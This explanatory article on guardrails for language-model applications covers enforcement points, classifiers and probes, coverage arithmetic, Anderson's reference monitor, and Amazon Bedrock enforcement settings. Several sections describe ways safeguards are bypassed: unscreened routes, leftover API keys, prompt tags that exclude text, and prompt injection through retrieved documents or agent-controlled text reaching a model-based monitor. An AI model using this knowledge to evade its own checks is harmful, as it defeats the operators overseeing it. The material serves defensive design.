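# Guardrails for language-model applications: screening every request, logging rejections and closing unscreened routes

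## What guardrails check and the routes a request can take

A guardrail is a check, separate from the language model, that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and can allow, block, alter or flag them. Companies use guardrails to turn away abusive or off-topic requests, keep personal data from leaking and hold back harmful answers. They add them to chat assistants, search tools and software agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or sending an email).

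A guardrail can check only the content that reaches it. However accurately it judges that content, whether a request reaches it depends on how the application around the model routes traffic.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer types this into an online shop's support assistant: "My kettle came cracked. Order 4471. Please refund my card, and ring me on this number if there's a problem."

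The message goes first to the application, the shop's own program. A check there can reject the message or change it before it reaches the model. *RAGOps* (2025), which describes how to run systems that answer from retrieved documents, gives masking and rephrasing as typical changes. Here the check might replace the phone number with a placeholder and pass on the rest.

The application then searches the shop's documents for useful passages, such as the returns policy and a page about damaged goods. A retrieval check inspects each passage before it enters the prompt, and can drop it or hide part of it. An old complaint may contain another person's address, or text that someone planted to mislead the model, and checking the customer's message about the kettle would not find either.

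The application then assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the customer's message and the remaining passages, and sends it to the model. For the kettle, the model first outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as "refund order 4471, £35". As OpenAI explains in *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), the developer's own code, not the model, runs the function, so a check can first compare the amount with the order or hold the refund for a member of staff. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it only reads data or also writes it, whether its effect is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

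The payment system returns a result, which the application passes to the model in a second call. This result is new content and may contain more of the customer's card record than the answer needs, so it is another place for a check. The model then writes its reply, which an output check can screen before the customer sees it.

Many applications stream the reply, showing words as the model produces them, which complicates the last step. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a safeguard with two modes. It can hold the whole reply and check it in one pass, or it can check and release each sentence as the model finishes it. In the second mode, a customer may already have read the first two sentences when the third fails the check.

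Published lists of these steps differ a little. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* adds a dialogue stage, where rules steer the conversation. *MAS-Guard* (2026) adds tool registration, when an agent gains access to a new function. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input and output checks are the most common.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) argues against checking after every tool call, because long tasks can involve dozens or even hundreds of calls and the checks would make the agent noticeably slow. It instead runs its check just before the final reply, so that the check can cover the reply together with all the calls and results that led to it. This is too late to prevent a wrong tool call. In the kettle example, the check can stop a wrong message to the customer, but the refund has already gone through.

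A verdict is the recorded result of one check on one piece of content. *LLM guardrails*, Brown's guide for the database company ClickHouse, lists four verdicts: allow, block, rewrite and flag. An enforcement point is the place on the request's path where a guardrail runs and its decision takes effect. The kettle request could pass through five or six enforcement points and get a verdict at each.

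### Kinds of check and what each can read

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule, such as a list of banned words, a length limit or a pattern that matches web addresses. It gives the same result every time, and a developer can say exactly why it fired. But it checks only the characters in a request, so a rule against the word "kill" also blocks a gardener who asks how to kill weeds.

A personal-data detector searches text for items such as names, phone numbers and card numbers. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a guardrail system at IBM, classes this detector as an extractor because it returns each item it finds and the item's type. The output also marks where each item is, so the application can mask a phone number and let the rest of the message through, whereas a yes-or-no check could only pass or stop the whole message. The IBM system also has comparison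 detectors, which match text against stored reference documents, for instance to find leaked company material or test a factual claim.

Small classifiers learn from labelled examples to sort a sentence or paragraph into categories such as violence or self-harm. They can react to phrasing that no word list anticipates, but their makers usually choose the categories. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) points out that safety classifiers with a fixed list of categories never receive the operator's written rule, so they cannot apply it. If the shop forbids its assistant to promise delivery dates, a classifier for hate speech and violence has no category for a promised date. *AgentTrust* (2026) finds that general text classifiers have a related limit with tools, because their verdict on a command depends on the surrounding wording rather than on whether the action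 is irreversible.

A second language model can take a rule as input. The developer writes a prompt that states the policy, appends the content to judge and turns the reply into a decision. The rule can be one the shop wrote that morning, though whether the second model actually applies it needs testing. Each check also requires an extra model run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

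Kramár and colleagues work mainly on a cheaper kind of check, the probe. A probe reads the model's internal activations, which are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) on the way to its output. In the simplest version, the probe takes the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the $n$ tokens in a message, multiplies each by a set of learned weights $w$ and averages the results:

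$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

The probe flags the message if $\sigma(s + b) > \tau$, where $b$ is a learned constant, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only this small sum to the computation. But only whoever runs the model has access to the activations, so a shop that rents a model over the internet normally cannot install its own probe.

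What a check can detect also depends on which part of the exchange it receives. The answer "Yes, two more tonight is fine" is harmless after a question about biscuits but may not be after one about painkillers, and a check that reads only outputs cannot tell these cases apart. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an "exchange classifier", which first assesses the prompt alone and then reads the answer, in batches of tokens, alongside the prompt. Sadhu and colleagues warn that, even for the same passage, screening it as a user's input and judging it as a model's response are not interchangeable uses of the same guard model.

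Classifiers and probes produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a violation. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks or flags. If 20 of 1,000 messages are harmful, a guardrail that catches 18 of them and also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either. Kramár and colleagues chose computer security as their test case partly because this trade-off is hard when harmful requests look very much like the ordinary requests of people defending their own systems.

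### Trained refusals and system prompts

Models also decline requests without any guardrail, because their developers train them to. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), the paper on an early guardrail toolkit, called this trained behaviour "embedded rails" and offered its "programmable rails" as a supplement. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security non-profit, accepts that training can be effective but says it is no guarantee, and prefers an independent system that inspects the output.

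A refusal looks similar to the customer whether a guardrail blocked the message or the model declined to answer, but the logs differ. A guardrail can record a verdict when it blocks a message. The model's own refusal often reaches the application as ordinary text containing an apology, which isn't marked as a rejection unless another check detects it.

A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation, such as "never promise a delivery date". Brown objects to relying on it because these instructions sit in the same input as the customer's words and the retrieved passages, and the model cannot reliably rank one above another. A guardrail runs in separate code. Brown also claims that nobody can persuade a guardrail, since it takes no part in the conversation. This is true of a length limit or a card-number pattern, but less clearly true of a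 second language model, which has to read the conversation to judge it.

People use the word "guardrail" loosely. Slack describes its guardrails as a layer on top of the models' built-in safety measures, but its list includes safety instructions in the prompt, which are not an independent control under OWASP's classification.

### Where to install a check

A team can put a guardrail in the application's code, in a gateway that several applications share, or in the service of the company that runs the model. This placement determines what content the guardrail receives. *guardscope*, a study of controls on software agents (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026), starts from the observation that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed.

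A check in application code can use the customer's identity, the retrieved passages and the arguments of the refund call as separate items, but every program needs its own check. In its guide to governed agents, OpenAI contrasts checks that developers attach to each agent with one central policy for a whole organisation. The per-agent checks suit narrow rules such as "is this question about our business?" Teams apply the central policy by calling the model through a wrapped client, a version of the provider's software library that runs the checks automatically. The policy does not cover programs that use the ordinary library.

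A shared gateway is a server that relays traffic between applications and model providers. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* describes one that inspects prompts going to the model and responses coming back. The safeguard in *PLLuM* sits in the same place, and because it accepts requests in a format that many programs already use, those programs need no new code. One installation can serve a whole company. But retrieved passages reach a gateway only as part of the finished prompt, and a function inside the application, such as one that issues refunds, may run without sending anything through the gateway. Applications can also bypass the gateway entirely unless the company blocks the other ways out of its network.

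The provider can screen calls on its own servers, whichever program sent them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system of this kind at Anthropic. The provider's servers are also the natural place to run probes. But the provider screens against its own policy. It doesn't know the shop's refund limit unless the shop supplies it, and it never receives calls the shop makes to a competitor's model.

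### Routes that a team may forget

A route is any way a request or its answer can travel between a caller and a model. The kettle message took one route, through the chat window on the shop's website. The same shop probably has others, and whoever designed the guardrail for the chat window may not know about them:

- Every night a batch job sends the day's conversations to a model for summaries. The analytics team wrote it, and it calls the model directly.
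- Staff use an internal tool to draft letters. The shop trusts its staff and screens nothing, although the complaints they paste into the tool come from customers.
- When the main provider has an outage, the application switches to a fallback model from another company. Checks inside the first provider's service do not follow the request there.
- A developer still has a direct API key, the secret string that lets a program call the model, from an early test. Calls with that key go around the gateway.
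- The chat window gains streamed replies, while the output check still expects a finished answer.

Agents add more routes. Toyoda and colleagues catalogue the paths an agent's actions can take, as well as those of model calls. Their list includes work that an agent delegates to a second agent, tools that call other tools, and background programs that keep running after the check on their launch has finished. Another route is what Brown calls shadow AI, in which teams use models without telling anyone and rarely install guardrails. Complete mediation is the security engineering term for requiring a check on every access.

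Coverage is the share of model calls on which the required check ran to completion. Brown defines it slightly more loosely, as the fraction of calls that passed through the check, which includes calls where the check timed out. Suppose the shop makes 10,000 model calls a day, 9,000 of them from the chat window, and only the chat window has an input check. If that check times out on 100 calls, its coverage is 89%. Coverage is measured separately for each check, so the shop's coverage for tool results might be zero. The total number of calls has to come from a source other than the guardrail's log, such as the provider's bill, because the log omits calls that never reached the guardrail.

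### Bypass and miss

A bypass occurs when content reaches the model or the user without going through the required check. Suppose the shop requires a personal-data check on everything it sends to a model, but its nightly batch job, which sends old support emails to the model for summaries, has no such check. If a customer typed a card number into one of those emails, the job sends the number to the model unchecked. A bypass like this can be accidental, and it can happen even if the detector in the chat window is excellent.

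A miss is harmful content that a guardrail inspected and wrongly allowed. Here the customer types the card number into the chat window, and the personal-data detector misclassifies the digits as an order number and returns "allow".

The same number leaked in both cases, but the repairs differ. A better detector or a lower threshold might have prevented the miss, whereas preventing the bypass requires a check on the batch job's route. The miss also leaves a verdict that a reviewer can later find and correct, while the bypass leaves none. Recall covers only content that the guardrail inspected, so it includes the miss but not the bypass.

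Toyoda and colleagues make the same distinction when they classify an agent's actions. "Checked" means only that the action crossed an enforcement point, whether or not the decision made there was right. "Bypassed" means that the action went ahead without crossing one. They add a third outcome, "prevented", for an action stopped by something outside the guardrail's policy, such as a network rule that blocks all direct outbound connections. If the shop had had such a rule, the batch job's call would have failed and the card number would not have left the shop's network, though the guardrail would still have issued no verdict.

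## Why an unscreened route matters: theory and arithmetic

The rule that a check must cover every route is older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly restricted access to the machine and cleared every user for the most secret data on it. Restricting access does not stop a legitimate user from writing a program to read files above their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a defence against such a user would need.

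### The reference monitor

Anderson's proposal was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson sets three requirements and gives a reason for each:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because its decisions are worthless once someone can alter it.
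- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in all cases, or that it always runs.

The reasoning about skipped checks applies to the shop's unscreened batch job. By Anderson's standard, that job is now part of the safeguard, so somebody would have to show that it never sends a card number, a question the analytics team probably never considered.

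Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including supporting software, and was far too big to verify. It also failed the requirement to resist tampering, since testers had broken into it several times.

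Anderson thought a more modest system, a program that only answers database queries, could be secure on similar hardware, provided that it checked every reference to the data and that its users could do nothing on the machine except send queries. The builders had to be trustworthy, because they could still hide a way in. Apart from that, the design's security depended on there being no second route to the data.

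### Complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) turned the always-invoked requirement into a general principle, complete mediation, which requires a system to check authority for every access to every object, including during startup, recovery from a failure, shutdown and maintenance. These cases include two of the shop's forgotten routes: the fallback model, used during recovery from an outage, and the developer's old API key, left over from testing.

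They were also sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since the authority may have changed since then. A guardrail has the same problem if the application stores an "allow" verdict for a document and skips the check next time. Someone may have edited the document, or the shop may have tightened its policy. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies the principle to software agents. In its design, a gatekeeper checks each request for personal data against the policy in force at that moment, and a separate firewall inspects every incoming prompt and outgoing response.

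Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, explains why unscreened routes last so long. A mechanism that lists what it permits tends to fail by refusing something legitimate, which the person refused soon complains about, whereas one that lists what it forbids tends to fail by allowing something it should not, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Most content guardrails are of the second kind, because they pass whatever they do not recognise as harmful. An unscreened route is just as easy to miss, because the batch job still delivers its summaries every morning and nothing about them looks wrong.

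Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design breaks one, somebody should review the problem and either fix it or establish that it is unimportant. For example, a job that sends a model only kettle dimensions can reasonably go without a personal-data check once somebody has confirmed that it sends nothing else.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Least privilege, another principle from the same list, had become a staple of security work. It gives each program only the permissions its job needs.

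### How far a statistical guardrail meets the requirements

A reference monitor can look up in a table whether a program may read a file, but a guardrail may have to decide whether a message is abusive, which it can't look up. This difference affects some of Anderson's requirements more than others.

Engineers can ensure that a guardrail is always invoked by making every route depend on it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes such an arrangement for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, in which every path an agent could use to make changes accepts only a central broker's credentials. The shop could do something similar by giving only its gateway a key that the model provider accepts. A forgotten script that bypasses the gateway would then fail with an error, prompting its owner to ask why.

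Under the theorem in *Stop Means Stop* (2026), every run has the stated safety properties if every operation with an outside effect waits for release by the gate. The theorem does not establish that these operations all wait, so engineers have to ensure it by placing the gate at the one point in the agent framework through which all tool calls pass. They can also scan the source code for calls that bypass the gate. The scan cannot follow calls that a program assembles while running, or calls inside other companies' code, so it only makes an accidental bypass less likely.

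Whether a guardrail is tamper-proof is harder to judge. Ordinary access controls can protect its code, threshold and learned weights. But when the guardrail is a language model, the text it is judging may influence the verdict without anyone touching the code. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that a model-based permission monitor received text that the agent controlled. They also concluded that rules written into the prompt meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

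A statistical guardrail can be only partly verified. Engineers can confirm that the code around a classifier runs it on each message, blocks the message on a timeout, and lets nothing through after a "block" verdict. But the classifier's judgement comes from a very large set of learned numbers, and no complete list of right answers exists to check it against, so they can only estimate its recall from examples.

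Anderson wrote that teams that try to break into a system can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the security of the system is unknown. A guardrail with a recall of 90% on 500 test messages may do much worse on messages that someone has deliberately written to differ from them.

One solution is to keep models out of the decision. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) does this for agents' tool calls and evaluates its own monitor against Anderson's criteria. It rates the monitor as only partly tamper-proof. The component simple enough to verify matches commands by their form, and by the paper's own account an adversary can get around it.

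The share of harmful requests that a guardrail stops depends on both its coverage, which a company can establish, and its recall, which the company can only estimate.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Let $h$ be the share of harmful requests that arrive on screened routes, and $r$ the guardrail's recall. The share of all harmful requests that the guardrail stops is

$$S = h \times r$$

If harmful requests are equally common on every route, $h$ equals the coverage. With coverage of 95% and recall of 90%, the guardrail stops $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$ of harmful requests.

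Suppose that half of the harmful requests on the screened routes move to the unscreened one. Then $h$ falls to 47.5%, and the guardrail stops $0.475 \times 0.90 = 42.75\%$ of harmful requests. The table shows this calculation for 200,000 model calls, 2,000 of them harmful.

| | Stopped | Missed | Bypassed | Coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common on every route | 1,710 | 190 | 100 | 95% | 90% |
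| Half of those on screened routes move | 855 | 95 | 1,050 | 94.5% | 90% |

A team would probably watch the last two columns, which hardly change. Only 950 of 200,000 calls took a different route, so coverage falls by about half a percentage point, and the detector is as good as before. The guardrail's log also contains half as many blocked requests, which the team might take as good news.

The same formula can be used to compare possible improvements. Before the move, a perfect detector would raise the share stopped to 95%, while screening the last route with the existing detector would raise it to only 90%. Improving the detector is therefore the better use of effort if harmful requests are equally common on every route. After the move, a perfect detector would stop only 47.5%, while screening the last route would still raise the share to 90%. The case for closing a small unscreened route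 depends on harmful requests being concentrated there, or on people being able to move them there.

These figures rest on assumptions that often fail.

The first calculation assumes that routes differ only in size, but they usually differ in content too, even when nobody means any harm. For example, the customer complaints that staff paste into the letter-drafting tool probably contain more personal data than the average chat message. If the unscreened 5% of calls carried 30% of the card numbers, the guardrail would stop 63% of all card numbers, not 85.5%. If those calls carried only product dimensions, it would stop close to 90%.

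The second calculation assumes that people can switch routes, and its figure of one half is an illustration that nobody has measured. A former contractor who kept a developer's API key can use it, but a customer in the chat window cannot. People who leak data by accident may not switch routes, since a customer who types a card number by mistake isn't looking for a way around the check.

Recall may also change when people move, because those most likely to try another route are the ones the guardrail has just blocked. In the extreme case, the guardrail would have caught all 950 requests that move. The screened routes then keep 760 requests that it catches and all 190 that it misses, so its recall there drops to 80% and the share stopped overall drops to 38%.

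The formula also counts each request once and treats all requests as equally bad. Someone the guardrail blocks can usually try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be 65%. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure shows only the direction of the error. The formula also omits the model's own refusals, which have the opposite effect, since the model may refuse an unscreened request and the bypass then does no harm.

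### What a perfect guard would require

Better detectors raise $r$, but for some policies no amount of engineering can bring it to 100% without blocking something harmless. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove this in their November technical report, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*.

In the theorem, a policy is a set $B$ of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output, always finishes, and returns "block" or "pass". It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, by blocking everything or passing everything. The theorem is that, for a model that can produce any finite string of characters, an exact guard exists if and only if $B$ is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether any given string is in $B$.

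One direction of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm can decide whether a string is forbidden, that algorithm can serve as the guard.

For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string $w$ is forbidden. They try every combination of prompt and random seed in a fixed order until the model produces $w$. The search always ends, because the model can produce any string. They then give the guard that prompt and $w$. An exact guard's verdict is correct, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides $B$. Therefore, if $B$ is undecidable, no exact guard can exist.

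Amer and colleagues extend this to show that every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many errors. If a guard were wrong about only a finite number of strings, a programmer could add a list of those strings with the right verdicts and make the guard exact, which is impossible. A guard that blocks all forbidden outputs therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, because a simple program can read the output once and report whether any of the phrases occurs. If the shop bans the words "guaranteed delivery", a guard can enforce that ban exactly. But the guard enforces the rule as written, so a ban on the word "kill" will also block the gardener who asks how to kill weeds.

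The policy "no program that would delete our order database when run" is undecidable. For any computation, one can write a program that carries it out and then, if it ends, deletes the database. The program is harmful exactly when the computation ends, so a perfect guard could determine whether any given computation ends. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it.

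Amer and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result and do not conclude that guardrails are ineffective. A real model stops at some maximum length, so it has only finitely many possible outputs, and for a finite set an exact guard always exists in principle. But for an undecidable policy, no single method can construct the right guard for every length limit. The theorem also does not show that errors are frequent. They prove that for any policy, any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones no more often than that rate. This guard passes a long but finite list of permitted outputs that covers nearly everything people receive, and blocks the rest.

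A low average error is little comfort if someone chooses requests in order to cause harm. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a given use comes from such a person, $\sigma$ the probability that this person then obtains a forbidden output which the guard passes, and $\lambda$ the least loss that follows. The expected loss per use is at least

$$\alpha \sigma \lambda$$

however rarely the guard errs on ordinary traffic. If one use in a thousand is hostile, half of those succeed and each success costs at least £10,000, the expected loss is at least £5 per use. This bound concerns misses, but an unscreened route has a similar effect. For anyone who can reach it, success no longer depends on the guard at all.

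The mathematics is not deep, and Amer and colleagues say that it follows from classical results, including Turing's. It has limited direct relevance to the shop, because the shop's replies are short and its rule against "abusive" messages doesn't define a set of strings. But it does affect what a contract can promise. If a contract says a system will "never output X", and X depends on meaning or effect, no inspection of outputs can guarantee this in general. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such a requirement as a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

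Actions can be screened more reliably than text. A monitor that watches a program run and stops it just before any action on a forbidden list, such as a refund above £50, is exact because it never has to predict what a piece of text will lead to. The proof requires that the forbidden actions are precisely specified, and that the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. The second condition includes Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

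### Limiting permissions instead of filtering text

If text guards are bound to make errors and action monitors need not, a company might do better to focus on controlling what the application can do. A filter with 90% recall is not a security boundary even at 100% coverage, because a determined enough attacker will find the 10% it misses.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a forceful version of this argument in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. In prompt injection, a model treats text in the material it is processing as an instruction. Many security engineers compare this with SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Engineers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. David C argues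 that current language models can't be fixed in this way. They have no separate channels for instructions and data, and only predict the next token from all the text so far.

He therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges induces to act on their behalf. Since designers cannot remove the confusion, they should assume it will happen and limit the damage, mainly with safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. A model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a simple rule he credits to a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have only the tools the shop would give a stranger. He warns against lists of known bad phrases, because an attack can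 be worded in endless ways, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

For the kettle refund, the shop could write the refund function so that it pays only for an order belonging to the logged-in customer, only once, only to the original card and never more than the purchase price. If a planted instruction in an old complaint then got past every check and the model requested a £5,000 refund, the function would reject the request. However the instruction was worded, the function would refund at most £35 on this order.

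This argument is right about what a filter can guarantee, but permission limits need complete mediation as much as filters do. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, the access checks were in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused could still go through the shell. The shop would have the same problem if the chat application enforced the refund limit but another program could call the payment system directly.

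Permission limits also allow wrong decisions. A customer whose kettle works can request a £35 refund and get it, because the request is within every limit. Such errors are hard to avoid, according to *Kairos* (2026), because whether an action is authorised often depends on what someone intended and where an instruction came from. A monitor that has to allow or refuse each action immediately can't establish either for certain, so it must sometimes refuse legitimate work or allow an attack. *Kairos* instead holds actions in a staging area and validates them together before they take effect. The shop could queue refunds until the evening and check the day's pattern before paying.

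Tight limits can also make agents less useful. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a rule that required human approval for every action an agent took on live systems. The rule made the agents nearly useless during incidents, when engineers most wanted their help. He prefers to let read-only queries run automatically and require approval only for changes that are hard to reverse. His company sells tools in this area, so he has a commercial interest in favoring controls on actions, but the difficulty he reports is plausible.

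Above all, permission limits cannot prevent harm that comes from the text itself. An assistant that tells a customer to take two more painkillers, or answers a complaint with abuse, has used only its permission to reply. A chatbot without tools has no other permission for the shop to remove. Amer and colleagues make this distinction formally. An exact monitor exists when the violation is an action on a list, but when the violation is the delivery of a forbidden message, the monitor has to judge the message before releasing it, with all the difficulties of judging text.

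The two measures therefore protect against different harms, and using one is not a reason to omit the other. David C writes about prompt injection, where the worst outcomes come from tools, and even there he recommends both making attacks harder and limiting what a successful attack can do. For harmful text, a check on every route is worth having even though some will get past it, because it stops a large share of the ordinary cases. It also wrongly blocks some harmless messages, and the number of these rises with the traffic it screens.

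Protecting personal data requires both limits on access and checks on text. An assistant without access to stored card records cannot leak them, whatever anyone writes to it. But some customers will type their card numbers into messages, and only a check on the text can mask those numbers before they reach the model. Code can also call for either kind of control, depending on how it is used. The shop can only judge the text of a script that the assistant writes for a customer to read, but if the shop's own server runs the script, a monitor can stop each forbidden action as the script attempts it, without having to predict what the script would do.

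## What product documentation says is and is not screened

A company that buys guardrails from a cloud provider or gateway vendor also takes on that vendor's settings. These determine which calls a guardrail inspects, how much of each call it inspects and what happens when it breaks down.

Vendors' documentation is good evidence of how they intend a product to work. It is most credible about limitations, because a vendor has little reason to invent weaknesses. But it cannot show how customers configure the product, and only a test can show whether the product works as described. Documentation also goes out of date. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, replaced one important guardrail setting between January and April 2026.

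### Amazon Bedrock: rejecting calls that name no guardrail

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that gives programs access to language models from Amazon and other companies. A customer can define a guardrail with checks such as content filters, forbidden topics, banned words and personal-data detection. A program can then name this guardrail in its request to a model.

In March 2025 AWS let administrators make guardrails compulsory for Bedrock calls. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes a condition that administrators can add to a program's permissions so that Bedrock rejects any call that doesn't specify the required guardrail. If the shop added this condition to the permissions for the developer's old key, a forgotten test script that specified no guardrail would stop working.

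The condition affects only the permissions that contain it. If a program has another permission that allows model calls without the condition, the call goes through. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025), an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, explains that an administrator can prevent this with an explicit "deny" rule, which applies whatever other permissions the caller has. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automatic test that fails any policy allowing model calls without a guardrail condition, including broad policies that allow every action in Bedrock.

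A call that names the right guardrail may still have only its input or only its output screened. Bedrock used to apply a guardrail's checks to both by default. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* reports that when AWS added the new permission condition, it also let customers apply the checks to inputs, outputs or both. A guardrail set to inputs only would satisfy the condition but leave the model's replies unscreened.

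### Amazon Bedrock: applying the guardrail automatically

Under the permission condition, every team still has to add the guardrail's name to each program's requests. On 3 April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) announced an alternative for all customers, in which Bedrock applies the guardrail whether or not a request names it.

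An AWS customer can group its accounts into an organisation under a management account. To screen model calls across the organisation, an administrator creates a guardrail in the management account and saves a numbered version, which the other accounts cannot alter. The administrator gives those accounts permission to use the guardrail, creates a policy that names it, and attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, the guardrail then applies to every model call that accounts covered by the policy make through Bedrock. The administrator of one account can also enforce a guardrail for that account alone.

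Suppose the shop's nightly batch job calls Bedrock from one of these accounts. The old support emails it sends would now go through the personal-data check, although the analytics team changed nothing and the security team may not know the job exists. This is close to complete mediation, but only for calls to Bedrock. AWS's ApplyGuardrail function can check text for models hosted elsewhere, but the program has to call it.

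Automatic enforcement raises coverage but doesn't affect recall. AWS claims that Bedrock's guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content (text and images). Its announcement doesn't explain how it measured this figure, and "up to" makes it a best case, so the shop shouldn't assume its own recall is 88%.

A call may be screened by three guardrails: one from the organisation, one from the account and one that the program specifies. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a preview guide from January for its European cloud, states that the call gets the union of their checks, and that the stricter setting applies where two guardrails contain the same check. The April announcement also describes a union. So if the organisation blocks card numbers and the chat team adds a ban on promised delivery dates, the chat assistant gets both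 checks, and the team cannot use its own guardrail to relax the organisation's. The company pays for each guardrail separately. Their use also counts towards the calling account's usage limits, so AWS advises checking that they are high enough.

### Text that a Bedrock caller can exclude

A program can tag parts of its prompt so that the guardrail screens only those parts. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, as it stood in July 2026, recommends this to save time and money. For example, a developer who trusts the standing instructions and the search results might tag only the customer's question.

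In the kettle example, this would exclude the old complaint that the application retrieved, so an "allow" verdict would cover only the customer's two or three sentences.

Administrators can override the tags. In the January preview, the `input_tags` setting could be "honor" or "ignore", and AWS told administrators to choose "ignore" to stop accounts from avoiding the guardrail. But the sample policy under that instruction used "honor", so anyone who pasted it unchanged would have let callers decide which input the guardrail screened.

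By April 2026 AWS had replaced this with separate settings for the system prompt and the conversation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*. Each can be "comprehensive", which ignores the tags, or "selective", which follows them. Both default to "comprehensive", which AWS recommends when an administrator doesn't want to rely on callers to tag the right content.

The two settings differ when a program uses no tags. Under "selective", the guardrail screens the whole conversation but none of the system prompt. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* still had these rules in May 2026, and its sample policy sets the system prompt to "selective". An administrator who copied it would leave the system prompt unchecked in every program that sends no tags. This may not matter much if the system prompt contains only the developer's own instructions, but some applications also put retrieved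 documents there.

According to the July page, Bedrock's detector for prompt attacks works only when tags are present, while all the other checks screen an untagged prompt in full. AWS's enforcement guides do not explain whether "comprehensive" removes this exception, so an administrator who relies on the detector should test it on an untagged prompt. AWS recommends that programs using tags choose a new random tag name for each request, so that outsiders cannot predict it.

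### Models, regions and mistakes in the policy

Bedrock enforcement covers every model unless the administrator supplies lists of models to include or exclude. AWS's *AccountEnforcedGuardrailInferenceInputConfiguration*, the technical reference for single-account enforcement, gives the same default. If a model appears on both lists, it is excluded.

A list of exclusions is safer than a list of inclusions because a model that the shop adopts next year is screened from the start, without anybody having to remember to add it. Some exclusions are probably necessary. The January guide warned that calls to models that do not support guardrails, such as embedding models, would fail with an error. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers, often for document search, so enforcing a guardrail on all models might have broken the shop's search for its returns policy. The sample policy from April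 and May excludes two embedding models, presumably for this reason.

Administrators also have to set up enforcement separately in each AWS region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). The guardrail must exist in each region, and the policy must name the right guardrail for each. If the shop's fallback model runs in a region that the policy omits, calls that switch to it during an outage don't get the compulsory check.

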